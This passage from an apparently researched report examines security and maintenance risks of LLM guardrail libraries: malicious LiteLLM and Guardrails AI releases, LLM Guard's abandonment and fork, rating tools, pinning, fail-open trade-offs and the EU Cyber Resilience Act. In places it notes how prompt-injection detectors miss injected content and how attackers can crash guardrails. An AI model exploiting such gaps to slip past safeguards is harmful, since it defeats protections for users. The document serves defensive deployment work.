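A broader sample suggests that these problems are common in software for language models. *SoK: Understanding Vulnerabilities in the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) analysed 529 reported vulnerabilities in 75 prominent projects. About half (50.3%) were in the application layer, the software that people build around models, and 42.7% were in the layer that handles the models themselves. Fixes existed for 56.7% of the vulnerabilities, but 8% of those fixes did not work, so about 52% of the vulnerabilities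 had an effective fix. Some of the others may have been too recent to have been fixed yet, so the eventual share could be higher. The study covers far more than guardrails, and its figures predate the AI tools that now find flaws and write patches.

### Updating quickly or waiting

Automated releases let maintainers, or an intruder, send code to every user within minutes. Updating quickly therefore brings deployers fixes but can also bring a tampered version. On 15 October, Palmer reported that users should make sure their copy of LiteLLM was up to date. Six days later, the newest version on PyPI was malware for an hour and 44 minutes.

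The risk depends strongly on how often a deployer installs the newest version. The table gives the chance that a system fetches each malicious release if it installs the newest version at regular intervals, with timing unrelated to the attack. For the Guardrails AI release, the exposure window is the two hours before researchers spotted it, although the quarantine may have come a little later.

| Malicious release | Time available | Weekly installation | Daily installation | Hourly installation |
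|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March (PyPI) | 40 minutes | 0.4% | 3% | 67% |
| Guardrails AI, May (PyPI) | 2 hours | 1% | 8% | 100% |
| LiteLLM, October (PyPI) | 1 hour 44 minutes | 1% | 7% | 100% |
| LiteLLM, October (Docker) | 2 hours 34 minutes | 2% | 11% | 100% |

The hourly column matters most for a company's CI. A busy team may build its application dozens of times a day, and if each build fetches the newest version of every package, at least one build will almost certainly pick up a malicious release. The CI system also holds the credentials for publishing the company's software, which a worm can use to spread from one project to the next.

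A deployer who waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided all of these versions, but would also have run known flaws for longer. A deployer who installs LiteLLM from PyPI every day would have had about a 10% chance of installing at least one of the two malicious releases in 2026. With a one-day wait, the four groups of LiteLLM fixes listed earlier would each arrive a day late, adding four days of exposure. If an attacker had a 1% chance of breaking in on each of those days (an invented figure), the wait would add a risk of about 4% and remove one of 10%. A week's wait would add 28 days of exposure and a risk of about 25%, which is worse than not waiting because it exceeds the 10% removed.

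How long it makes sense to wait therefore depends on the daily chance of a break-in. For a gateway that anyone on the internet can reach, that chance could be well above 1% once attackers have a working exploit, and then even a one-day wait may be too long. A library inside a private application, with no login page to attack, may face a far smaller risk, which would allow a longer wait.

A short wait also helps only if somebody else notices the problem in that time. Outside researchers caught these releases quickly. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared at 13:41 UTC on 21 October, two hours after the upload, while the malicious Docker images were still available. But attackers can adapt by writing malware that does nothing for the first week, and the backdoor in xz Utils went unnoticed in a published release for five weeks.

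Going back to an old version is only a temporary solution. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one, but 1.82.6 contained the flaws that Check Point later announced. After the October attack, the Korean post told affected users to reinstall 1.106.2. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) listed a critical flaw in every 1.106 release before 1.106.5. A deployer who followed the October advice and then stopped updating was running a gateway that let anyone who could connect to it read its files.

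## What happens when maintenance ends: abandoned packages and LLM Guard

BerriAI still publishes fixed versions of LiteLLM, so deployers who have fallen behind can upgrade. LLM Guard users have no new fixes to install, because its last release came out in May 2025. Its owner archived the code fourteen months later, when people were still downloading it about 267,000 times a month. Many other packages have been abandoned too, and researchers have measured how often this happens and what users do about it.

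### How many packages lose their maintainers

Programmers install most JavaScript packages from npm, a public index like Python's PyPI. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 widely used npm packages, each with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had archived it or announced that they had stopped, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years without activity. By this definition, maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages, or 15%, in six years.

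The true share is probably higher. The researchers needed two years of records before and after a silent stop to recognise it, so they could find such cases only in the middle two years of the six-year period. They also missed projects whose maintenance declined slowly without an announcement. Abandoned packages had about as many downloads and GitHub stars as the others, so users could not tell from a package's popularity whether it would be abandoned.

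Other definitions give much larger figures. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) classed about 74,000 of the 130,000 packages then on PyPI, or 57%, as abandoned. That count is too high, as the paper acknowledges, because it includes finished packages, such as a small date formatter that may need no changes for years. A guardrail is rarely finished in that sense. *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem* (2025) cites a study by Ait and colleagues in which more than half of 1,127 repositories became inactive within four years. Even the lowest of these figures makes abandonment an ordinary risk for anyone who plans to use a guardrail library for several years.

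### What users of an abandoned package do

Miller and colleagues then followed 2,288 public projects that directly used one of the abandoned packages and were still active. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed the package, after an average of 13.5 months. Excluding automatic updates, 17% of similar projects installed an ordinary update and 44% installed a security fix, so developers reacted much more to a known flaw than to a package being abandoned.

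The 18% understates how often projects that stay active respond. A project needed only one commit after the abandonment to enter the sample, and many became inactive before they had much reason to act. The study also had no access to companies' private code, where most guardrails run. A bank with a rule against unsupported software might react faster, although public projects with commits from company email addresses were not significantly more likely to remove the package. Projects that kept their other dependencies up to date were significantly more likely to remove it.

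At any given time, users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainers had announced the end of maintenance as one whose maintainers had stopped without notice. If 18% of users would drop a silent package by a certain date, that ratio implies that 27% would drop an announced one (1 − 0.82^1.58) and nearly three quarters would still keep it. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a notice, because the researchers dated a silent ending from the last commit, when no user could know that it was the last.

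### Flaws that survive in copies

Developers sometimes copy another project's files into their own instead of installing the package. If the original project later fixes a flaw, the copies keep it unless somebody updates them. Researchers call these remaining flaws orphan vulnerabilities.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) took 3,615 files in which a project had fixed a published flaw and searched 173 million repositories for exact copies of the earlier versions. They found about three million copies in 719,000 projects. Projects had later updated only 3.3% of the copies to the fixed version, and 94.4% had never changed.

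Most of those projects probably put nobody at risk. Of those on GitHub, 83% had no stars, and at least half of all the projects had been active for only a month. The search also counted some copies from before the flaw entered the original file, and it did not check whether a project ran the flawed code. More worryingly, half of the copied flaws in projects with at least 100 stars lasted more than three years. When the researchers wrote to popular projects that published a security contact, half of those with a flaw fixed it within a month, which suggests that many maintainers hadn't known about it.

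Security scanners that match package names and versions miss copied files and can miss renamed packages. The depscope.dev page *akto-llm-guard* lists a copy of LLM Guard that the company Akto publishes on PyPI under that name. A warning about "llm-guard" would not automatically cover the copy. Its version number, 0.3.17, makes it look like the next release after LLM Guard's 0.3.16, but Protect AI never published a 0.3.17.

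### How LLM Guard wound down

Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source projects, dates LLM Guard's repository to 27 July 2023. Its first owner was the start-up Laiyer AI. Protect AI (2024) announced on 31 January 2024 that it had bought Laiyer AI and would offer a commercial version of LLM Guard. The release dates in Protect AI's *Changelog* show that work then slowed.

| Period | Releases | Owner |
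|---|---|---|
| August to December 2023 | 17 | Laiyer AI |
| 2024 | 7 | Protect AI from the end of January |
| 2025 | 1 | Protect AI, part of Palo Alto Networks from July |
| 2026, up to the archiving in July | 0 | Palo Alto Networks |

The count for 2024 includes a release that the changelog dates to January 2023, before the project existed.

Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced its plan to buy Protect AI on 28 April 2025. LLM Guard's final release followed on 19 May, and the purchase was completed on 22 July. According to Ben, development slowed through 2025 and early 2026, after the acquisition. The changelog suggests the slowdown began earlier, because it shows no releases in the nine months before May 2025. Palo Alto Networks' purchase may have ended the project, but it did not cause that first slowdown.

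Ben is also the source for the exact archive date, 9 July 2026. His employer sells a replacement, but it would gain nothing by moving the date a few days. Cankurt confirms that the repository is archived and reports Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the project or its detection models, which LLM Guard downloads from Hugging Face.

Common measures of a project's health gave little warning. In mid-2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai / llm-guard issue stats* put the average time to close an issue at 15 days and counted 140 proposed changes, but 118 of those came from a bot that suggests newer dependencies, which made the team look busier than it was. Ecosyste.ms' later figures imply that one person made about 80% of the project's commits. During the nine-month gap between the last two releases, Snyk's *llm-guard*, an automatic rating, still listed the project's maintenance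 as "Healthy". RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* shows that the latest commit was three months old at one point in roughly the same period. Open issues rose from 29 in May 2025 to 37 in dev.co's *llm-guard*, which dates the last update to 15 December 2025.

Users kept downloading LLM Guard after its releases stopped. Seven months after the final release, Cloudsmith's *llm-guard* page showed about 60,000 downloads a week. By June 2026, pepy.tech's *llm-guard* page showed 266,751 in 30 days, or about 62,000 a week. These totals include automated builds, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. Both counts also predate the project's archiving, so they cannot show whether anyone stopped using the package because of the archive notice.

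Vendors' own figures also warrant caution. In a 2024 announcement, Protect AI reported more than 2.5 million downloads of LLM Guard a month, but pepy.tech counts only about three million in total. Protect AI's figure may have included downloads of the detection models.

### What stopped and what still works

The final release of LLM Guard fixed a serious fault in two scanners. When set to redact text that matched a pattern or a list of forbidden words, they had redacted only the first match. A reply containing two credit card numbers could have reached the user with the second one intact. This is an enforcement failure like those Liao reproduced. In the quarter before June 2026, about 39% of downloads were of versions other than the final release, mostly older ones that still had the fault.

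No one will fix the next flaw of this kind in the original package. If flaws in LLM Guard last four years on average, as they did in the large C projects, roughly half of those introduced in 2023 and 2024 were still undiscovered when the project closed.

LLM Guard had already started to fall behind new versions of Python. Python 3.13 became stable in October 2024, and LMartinezEXEX reported in *Support Python 3.13 (relax python_requires upper bound)* that LLM Guard would not install on it. LLM Guard's final release, seven months after Python 3.13 came out, still excluded that version. Deployers can stay on Python 3.12 for now, but Python's developers will eventually stop fixing that version too.

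The libraries that LLM Guard depends on pose a similar problem. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / protectai/llm-guard issues and pull requests* shows that in 2024 the project set an upper limit on the version of PyTorch, the library that runs its models, and that the bot kept proposing to raise it one step at a time. The secrets scanner was updated the same way. Its patterns for passwords and access keys come from another project, and LLM Guard received new ones only when somebody accepted a newer version of that project. The patterns may still be improving, but nobody at Protect AI is adding the new ones to LLM Guard.

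A frozen limit can also keep out security fixes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5197* (2025), published in August, describes a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers that lets crafted text tie up the processor. Version 4.53.0 fixes it. A deployer whose copy of LLM Guard won't accept that version would have to override the limit and test the result. This flaw is in code that converts models between formats, which a running guardrail may never use, so it is a better example of the difficulty of updating than of an actual danger.

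Protect AI's prompt-injection model will not improve either. LLM Guard adopted version 2 in April 2024, and that version appears to be the one that missed nearly all the injected tables in Mozilla.ai's test. Someone had also asked for German support in 2024. Deployers who need German support or better detection of injected tables now have to train a model themselves or switch to another one.

LLM Guard still works as it did on the day it was archived. The package installs, the scanners run on the deployer's own machines, and the same text gets the same verdict as before. The main outside dependency is the set of models on Hugging Face, which Protect AI could remove. Deployers can guard against this by saving copies, since LLM Guard can load models from a local folder.

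How urgently a deployer needs to replace LLM Guard depends on the application. *Designing Abandabot* reports interviews with 22 open-source maintainers, who named four things that make an abandoned dependency matter: how deeply it is built in, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. LLM Guard is fairly easy to replace, because an application usually calls it in only a few places and other guardrails cover most of its checks. The importance of its function varies more. A team that uses it to reject gibberish can take its time, but one that relies on it to keep customers' data out of prompts has a strong reason to switch soon.

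### What the fork fixes and what users have to trust

*LLM Guard Rails*, the PyPI description of the fork *llm-guardrails-maintained*, lists repairs to several scanners. The scanner that hides personal details did not properly apply the deployer's language setting, so it could presumably miss names in languages other than the default. The prompt-injection scanner incorrectly set up its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The scanner for malicious links could fail with an error because a setting was missing. The fork also supports Python 3.13 and 3.14 and requires newer versions of two dependencies whose older versions have known flaws.

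The language setting bug is probably the most dangerous of these, because the application would keep running as if the details had been hidden. A deployer would notice the link scanner error much sooner.

The fork's description uses "we", but its code is in one person's GitHub account. That person may be careful and honest, but Lasse Collin had equally little reason to distrust Jia Tan, and the fork's users are letting a stranger run code inside their applications.

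Before installing the fork, a deployer needs to know what changed since LLM Guard 0.3.16. Reviewing the changes is manageable because the fork's installable file is 151 kB, compared with 137 kB for the original. The deployer should compare the package on PyPI with the public repository, since in the xz attack the harmful script was only in the release. They also need to know who else could publish a release if the maintainer loses interest, and whether anyone can retrain the detectors. The fork's listed improvements include a new scanner with ten or more patterns but no retrained model.

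The maintainer uploaded the fork without Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that ties an upload to a particular CI workflow instead of a stored password. That is a weakness, but Protect AI also uploaded its final release without Trusted Publishing, according to PyPI's *llm-guard* page. An official pipeline can also publish malware, as happened with LiteLLM's October release.

Carelessness is a more likely problem than malice. The installation instructions in an earlier release of the fork gave the command "pip install llm-guard", which installs the original package without any of the fork's repairs.

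The fork has a new name because the fork's maintainer does not control the old one. PyPI has a procedure for transferring an abandoned name, but *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* notes that it routinely takes longer than forking and renaming. The new name has a security benefit, since nobody can send new code to existing LLM Guard users just by starting a fork. However, those users get the repairs only if they hear about the fork and switch to it.

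### Archiving compared with silent neglect

Ben considers archiving a project more honest than abandoning it silently, but thinks the practical outcome for users is the same. Miller and colleagues' results suggest that he is too pessimistic, because users left packages faster when the abandonment was announced. Archiving also settles disputes about whether a project is still maintained, which can otherwise delay a rescue. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes maintainers who merge spelling corrections and dependency updates for years while every difficult problem stays open. When somebody proposes a fork, others point to the recent activity as proof that the project is alive.

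Protect AI would have given users another year to plan if it had archived LLM Guard soon after the final release. The archive notice is also easy to miss, because automated builds fetch the package from PyPI without visiting GitHub, and the last release's description still says "we're constantly improving and updating the repository".

Archiving also stops users from reporting faults or sharing workarounds in the place where others would look for them. Protect AI could have reduced this harm by naming a fork or another library to move to before archiving LLM Guard. Miller and colleagues recommend that departing maintainers also consider writing to the projects that use their package. This is feasible for many npm packages, because an abandoned one had only about 19 active public users on average, but it would reach few users of LLM Guard. Cloudsmith lists three packages that depend on LLM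 Guard, so most of its 60,000 weekly downloads probably come from private code that Protect AI cannot see.

LLM Guard's MIT licence lets anyone keep running, changing and republishing the code, whatever the owner decides. Customers of closed products lack this protection. Ben mentions Humanloop, a commercial platform for building with language models, which shut down after its team joined Anthropic, leaving customers with no code to fork.

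The right to fork the code is most useful to organisations that can maintain the fork. A company with two engineers to spare can maintain the four or five scanners it needs and ignore the rest. Without those engineers, a company has only the frozen code even if it forks the repository, and a paid product with a contract that required a year's notice might have served it better.

### Buyers and the other early guardrails

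LLM Guard is one of several early guardrail products that larger companies have bought. AppSec Santa's *Lakera Alternatives* reports that Check Point bought Lakera, the maker of a closed guardrail service, in September 2025 and integrated the technology into its own platform. Beam's *Is guardrails-ai/guardrails still actively maintained?* (2026) found in October that the project's last commit was made on 26 August, before Harvey announced its purchase of Guardrails AI.

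| Guardrail | Bought by | Last dated release or commit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Protect AI, January 2024; Palo Alto Networks, July 2025 | Release in May 2025 | Archived |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey, September 2026 | Commit in August 2026, as of October | Open, but slowing |
| Lakera Guard | Check Point, September 2025 | Closed code | Part of a larger product |
| NeMo Guardrails | Nobody; NVIDIA started it | Several releases in 2026 | Active |

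Four products are too few to show that acquisitions cause guardrail projects to decline. A start-up may sell because it can no longer afford to maintain its free software, which would then have declined anyway, and buyers sometimes add staff. But all four cases involve a conflict of interest, because a company that sells a security product has little reason to improve a free one that does the same work. Protect AI had this conflict from January 2024, when it announced the commercial version of LLM Guard.

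A month or two without commits at Guardrails AI is also far short of the two years of inactivity that Miller and colleagues required. But combined with the founders' move to Harvey's own projects, it is a reason for caution. Cankurt's review, updated on 25 October 2026, recommends Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails as maintained replacements for LLM Guard. A deployer who chose Guardrails AI on that advice could soon have to migrate again.

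Ben's preferred solution, a gateway, does not remove this risk. On 29 May 2026, six weeks before it archived LLM Guard, Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes an AI gateway. The company has not linked the two decisions, but anyone who had already moved from LLM Guard to Portkey depends on the same owner again.

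## What deployers can check and do, and how well it works

Several guardrails that deployers chose in 2023 have since changed owners, and one has closed. A deployer choosing a guardrail now can check for warning signs first and set up the software so that a failure does less harm. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on guardrails, so the support for them comes mostly from studies of other packages, the attacks of 2026 and arithmetic.

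### What a Scorecard total measures

OpenSSF Scorecard is a free program that examines a project's GitHub repository and scores it from 0 to 10 on each of 18 security practices. For example, it checks whether someone reviews changes before they are merged, whether the project shows recent activity, whether it uses a fuzzer and whether it signs its releases. The overall score is a weighted average, in which a check has a weight of 10 if the risk is critical, 7.5 if it is high, 5 if it is medium and 2.5 if it is low (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022, *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*). Scorecard leaves a check out of the average when it finds no conclusive evidence.

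These weights don't suit guardrails very well. The check for whether a project runs tests in CI is classed as low-risk and carries only 2.5 of the 105 weight points, so a guardrail with no automatic tests and full marks for everything else would score about 9.8 out of 10. The check also can't show whether any test covers what the library does after a detection.

Among 2,422 JavaScript and Python packages, Zahan and colleagues found that each extra point in a package's total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, although they had expected fewer. The score explained only 4% of the variation. The likely reason for the association is reporting bias. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and the researchers suggest that people test and attack popular packages more and so report more of their flaws. The researchers had no popularity data for individual packages,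 so they could not adjust for it.

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025), a much larger study, found the opposite. It examined 146,951 JavaScript packages and adjusted for downloads, age, size, contributors and number of dependencies. Repositories with a total above the median had 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities than similar ones below it, a modest difference given the average of 16.4.

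The two results are compatible because the first study counted flaws that people had reported, while the second counted flaws that were still open, including those in dependencies. A busy, careful project could easily have many reported flaws but few open ones.

The second result may also be partly circular. Zahan and Williams took their counts of open vulnerabilities from one of Scorecard's 18 checks, and they describe the total score as an average of all 18. If they included that check in the total, it alone would lower the score of a typical repository with ten or more open vulnerabilities by about 1.3 points, because so many of the other checks returned no result.

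Having a licence file was among the five practices most closely linked to the number of open vulnerabilities. A licence can't prevent a flaw, so the checks probably measure how carefully a project is run as well as the effect of each practice. A very low total score is a reason for a deployer to look more closely, but there is little reason to prefer a project that scores 7 to one that scores 6.

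### An AI-specific rating

LibVulnWatch, presented at two research workshops in 2025, rates AI libraries on licence, security, maintenance, dependencies and regulatory compliance. Its developers applied it to 20 popular libraries and reported up to 19 previously unreported risks in each. They also report that it covers 88% of Scorecard's checks, but this does not establish that its findings are correct.

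The public leaderboard marks all 27 entries as "verified" but does not explain who verified them or how. It includes no guardrail libraries. The ratings are also hard to interpret. According to the leaderboard, a lower score means lower risk, yet PyTorch's permissive licence gets a 5 and a licence listed as proprietary gets a 1. Reversing the scale doesn't solve the problem, because MXNet, listed as inactive, would then score better on maintenance than LangChain, listed as active. A deployer should treat the reported risks as leads to investigate until somebody checks a sample by hand and publishes the share that were real.

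### Four signals to check by hand

A deployer can learn more about a guardrail from an afternoon with its repository than from either rating.

**Time to fix.** For each of a project's last five or ten serious bugs, the deployer can measure the time from the first report to the release containing the fix. Most users install releases, so they don't get a fix when it enters the repository. With so few bugs, this check can distinguish a project that takes days from one that takes months, but it can't rank two good projects.

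Deployers can count how many people, excluding bots, have approved changes in the past six months. This is more useful than Scorecard's "Maintained" check, which looks for recent activity that one person could supply. At LLM Guard, one person had made about 80% of the commits. Deployers can also check whether the maintainers all work for one company, since that company could reassign them all at once.

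**Tests of the enforcement path.** The deployer can look in the test files for a test that puts forbidden text in a model's answer and checks that the user never receives it. Each route the deployer will use, such as streamed answers or tool calls, should have a similar test. This signal is the most directly connected to protection, because the tests target the faults that Liao reproduced.

**Release signing.** A signature or a record of the build lets users check that a package came from the project's own pipeline. Scorecard's signing check returned no result for 97.7% of the packages that Zahan and Williams studied, because it covers releases on GitHub and most of those projects published through a package index. Python guardrails are usually published on PyPI, so a deployer has to look there for the signature or build record.

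A deployer could not have used any of the four to predict Harvey's purchase of Guardrails AI. All four describe a project's present condition, so a deployer needs to repeat the check, perhaps twice a year.

### How long users take to install fixes

Even if a project fixes a vulnerability quickly, the fix protects only the people who install it. Zahan and Williams found that JavaScript packages kept using a vulnerable dependency for a median of 940 days after a fixed version was available, based on the roughly 22,000 packages with data. Many of these packages were barely maintained, so a company with a security team should update faster.

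GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) reports a more favourable result for over 45,000 repositories that had been active every month for two years. Those that automatically received a proposed update from Dependabot, GitHub's updating bot, patched 13 days sooner, or 1.4 times as fast. These figures imply that patching took about 32 days with the bot and 45 without it. Teams that turn on such a tool may be more careful anyway, so the bot may not account for all 13 days. The data are from 2020, when attackers had no AI agents to turn a published fix into an exploit within a day.

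### Pinning versions and waiting

Deployers can pin a dependency, which means naming the exact version that every build must use. They can also record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A pinned build doesn't install new releases until somebody changes the pin, so it would have avoided all three malicious releases of Guardrails AI and LiteLLM in 2026.

The risk of pinning is that nobody updates the pinned version. In Zahan and Williams's matched comparison, packages that scored well on pinning took longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. This is consistent with that risk but is only indirect evidence, because the pinning check mainly covers build files and CI workflows.

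A sensible compromise is to pin every dependency, let a bot propose each new version, and accept the proposal after a few days if the tests pass and nobody has reported a problem. Adding three days to GitHub's figure of 32 gives 35, still ten days fewer than in repositories without a bot. Most of the usual delay is therefore not deliberate caution, and a team that removes that part has time for a short wait. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, somebody should be able to skip the wait for its fix after reading the changes.

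Checking signatures adds protection against an attacker who has stolen only the password for uploading packages. It failed against LiteLLM's October release because the attacker controlled the pipeline that signs the packages. A deployer who can't do both should choose pinning over checking signatures.

### Limiting what the guardrail can reach

A deployer can also limit what a malicious release could steal by running the library as a separate service with only the credentials it needs. The library then can't access the application's database passwords, though it can still read every message it checks.

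Allowing outgoing connections only to a short list of addresses would probably have stopped the malicious Guardrails AI release, which had to download a second program before it could do anything. A gateway is harder to confine because it has to hold the keys for model providers. A deployer using a gateway can give each application its own key with a spending limit, which makes a stolen key less valuable and easier to cancel.

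No study has measured how much these limits reduce losses. The reason to use them is that they don't depend on anyone noticing the attack. They add a network connection, which slows each request slightly and can fail.

### What happens when the guardrail crashes

When a detector crashes or takes too long, the software can refuse the message (fail closed), which inconveniences legitimate users during the outage, or let it through unchecked (fail open), which exposes the application to harmful messages.

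Suppose N messages arrive during an outage and a share π of them are harmful. The guardrail normally stops a share s of the harmful ones, and letting one through is λ times as bad as refusing a harmless message. Then

cost of failing closed = N × (1 − π)

cost of failing open = N × π × s × λ

Failing closed does less harm overall than failing open when λ is greater than (1 − π)/(πs). Here λ is how many times as bad a harmful message is as a refusal, π is the share of messages that are harmful, and s is the share of harmful messages the guardrail normally stops. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail normally stops 84% of harmful messages, λ has to be above about 1,200. Many chatbots don't meet that condition, and failing open can be a reasonable choice for them.

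The calculation changes if an attacker can cause the crash, for instance by sending very long messages. If 5% of the messages during the outage are harmful, λ only needs to be about 23. But an attacker who can crash a guardrail that fails closed can shut down the whole service.

A deployer can set different rules for different actions when the guardrail is down. An agent might keep answering questions but stop making payments or deleting files. A simple pattern check on the same machine can also apply the most serious rules until the main detector recovers. The deployer should switch the detector off in a test system to see what happens, because the documentation may not match the code.

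### An alarm for silence

A guardrail that stops blocking often looks like one with nothing to block. A deployer with heavy traffic can tell the difference from the block rate. The example chatbot with 100,000 messages a day blocks about 2,090 of them, nearly all by mistake. That is about 22 every 15 minutes, so 15 minutes without a block almost certainly means there is a fault, unless traffic has stopped too.

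The alarm is much slower for rare events. If blocks arrive independently at an average rate of r a day, the chance of none in t days is

P(no blocks) = e^(−rt)

A working guardrail that averages two blocks a day has a 14% chance of blocking nothing on a given day. The deployer would have to wait 2.3 days for the chance of seeing no blocks to fall below 1%. With an average of one block a month, the wait would be almost five months.

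The overall block rate can also hide a broken route. If a route with a fifth of the traffic loses its verdicts, the block rate falls by about a fifth, which a deployer could mistake for a day with fewer requests to block. Separate counts for each route and each rule make the fault visible. They would still not have revealed the regex fault in NeMo Guardrails if the check had never worked, because its block rate would have been zero from the start. For rare rules and new checks, the deployer can send a harmless marker that should be blocked through the live system every hour and raise an alarm if it gets through. This is in effect a canary contract that runs continuously.

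### When a second guardrail helps

If two detectors each miss 10% of harmful messages and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%, and with perfect correlation the second detector adds nothing.

A deployer who runs two prompt-injection detectors and blocks whatever either one flags can still miss most attacks of some kinds. In Mozilla.ai's test, Sentinel caught 2% of the injected tables and ProtectAI v2 caught 4%, so together they would have caught at most 6%. On emails they caught 82% and 58%, so together they would have caught at least 82%. But Sentinel wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless prompts and ProtectAI v2 about 25%, so using both would block at least about a quarter of harmless prompts.

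A deployer can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same labelled messages and counting the ones that both miss. If each detector misses 10% of 200 harmful messages and their misses are independent, about two messages should get past both. Eleven shared misses would suggest a correlation of about 0.5.

Two detectors inside one library also share its enforcement path. In the earlier example where a broken route lost a fifth of the verdicts, even perfect detection stopped only 74% of harmful messages, so more detectors could not raise protection above that. A second guardrail in a different place, such as a gateway that extracts the text with its own code, can catch harmful messages that the first one lets through. If each independently stopped 67% of harmful messages, together they would stop 89%. But each added guardrail is another program that reads every message and that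 an attacker could compromise.

### Paying maintainers or keeping a fork

Paying maintainers helps most where a shortage of money is the problem, as it was at OpenSSL before Heartbleed. A donation is unlikely to change how NVIDIA staffs NeMo Guardrails, so a deployer might do more good by contributing tests for the routes it uses. Unlike a donation, a support contract with a small project can specify how quickly the maintainer will fix serious flaws and how much notice users will get before maintenance ends.

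A fork protects a deployer from losing the code, but somebody still has to maintain it. A company can neglect its fork once the engineer who made it moves on, much as projects neglected the copied files that Reid and colleagues traced. Saving a copy of the code and models takes little effort and is sensible for every deployer. Maintaining a fork makes sense only if the company would otherwise have to write its own guardrail or needs a fix that the upstream maintainers will not accept.

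### Open code or a hosted service

With a hosted guardrail, the application sends each message to a provider's servers and receives a verdict. The provider can fix a flaw for every customer at once, without waiting for them to install an update. It can also retrain its detectors on attacks against many customers, and a contract can require it to have someone on call. For a company with no engineers to spare, these advantages can easily outweigh the loss of control.

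Open code has the advantage that outsiders can inspect it.

| Question | Open library | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a detection? | Anyone can read the code | Customers can test it but not read it |
| How quickly did past flaws get fixed? | Often visible in the repository | Only what the provider publishes |
| How good is the detector? | Anyone can test a saved copy | Customers can test it if the terms allow |
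| Has the detector changed? | Only when the deployer updates, if the model runs locally | Possibly at any time |
| Who can read the messages? | Mainly the deployer | The provider as well |
| What remains if the owner closes it? | The code and any saved models | Nothing |

Every fault Liao reproduced was in public code. Similar faults may be just as common in hosted products, but researchers cannot compare their code before and after a repair, so a lack of published faults is not evidence of quality. Public code also helps attackers, who can practise against an open detector on their own machines without anyone noticing. A hosted provider can limit attempts and watch for suspicious ones.

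Neither type has a clear record of better protection. A deployer who chooses a hosted service should run its own test messages every day, since a change in the verdicts may be the only sign that the provider has changed the model. The contract should require notice of model changes, security incidents and closure. The application still needs its own code to act on the verdict, and a rule for when the service is unreachable.

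### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware products on the EU market. Springlex's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* reproduces the dates when the Act enters into force and when it applies.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
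| 11 December 2027 | Everything else |

The reporting duty is therefore already in force. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notice, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market (Fermigier, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). A company that sells installable software containing LiteLLM would have to report an exploited LiteLLM flaw in that product, even though BerriAI wrote the code.

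From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care that the components they include don't weaken the product's security. This explicitly covers free open-source components. The act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking for known flaws in public databases, or running extra security tests. The tests are the most useful of these checks for a young guardrail project, because its short list of known flaws is little evidence that it is secure.

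A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it has written. It must handle flaws in the whole product for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. LLM Guard was archived about three years after its code was first made public. A manufacturer that included it in a product with five years of support would have to fix any flaws in it alone or replace it.

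The act does not cover every deployer. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance, says that software used only remotely generally falls outside the act. A bank with a chatbot on its website would usually be exempt. If the bank put the chatbot in a phone app, the servers behind it could count as part of the app, because one of the app's functions would not work without them. The guardrail on those servers might then be covered too. Many hosted guardrails probably fall outside the act for the same reason the website does, so their customers have to get similar promises by contract.

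The act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations other than manufacturers that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that they take part in development. These duties do not include a minimum support period, so a steward could still archive a guardrail at any time.

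Official and community guides differ on when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes stewards' reporting duty alongside manufacturers' and gives no separate date for it. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) gives 11 December 2027 as the start of stewards' duties. The CRA's text supports OpenSSF's date, because the article that extends reporting to stewards is not among those that apply early.

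It is less clear which guardrail companies are stewards. Orrick explains that a company offering both a free and a paid version is a steward for the free one, and that selling support separately does not make free software commercial. But free software can count as commercial if its owner uses it to make money from other products. NVIDIA's library connects to NVIDIA's own models, and lawyers would need to judge whether it fits that description.

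The act also provides for voluntary security certificates for open-source software, which could save each deployer from repeating the same checks. Fermigier reported in September 2026 that no scheme for issuing them existed yet.

### A worked assessment of NeMo Guardrails

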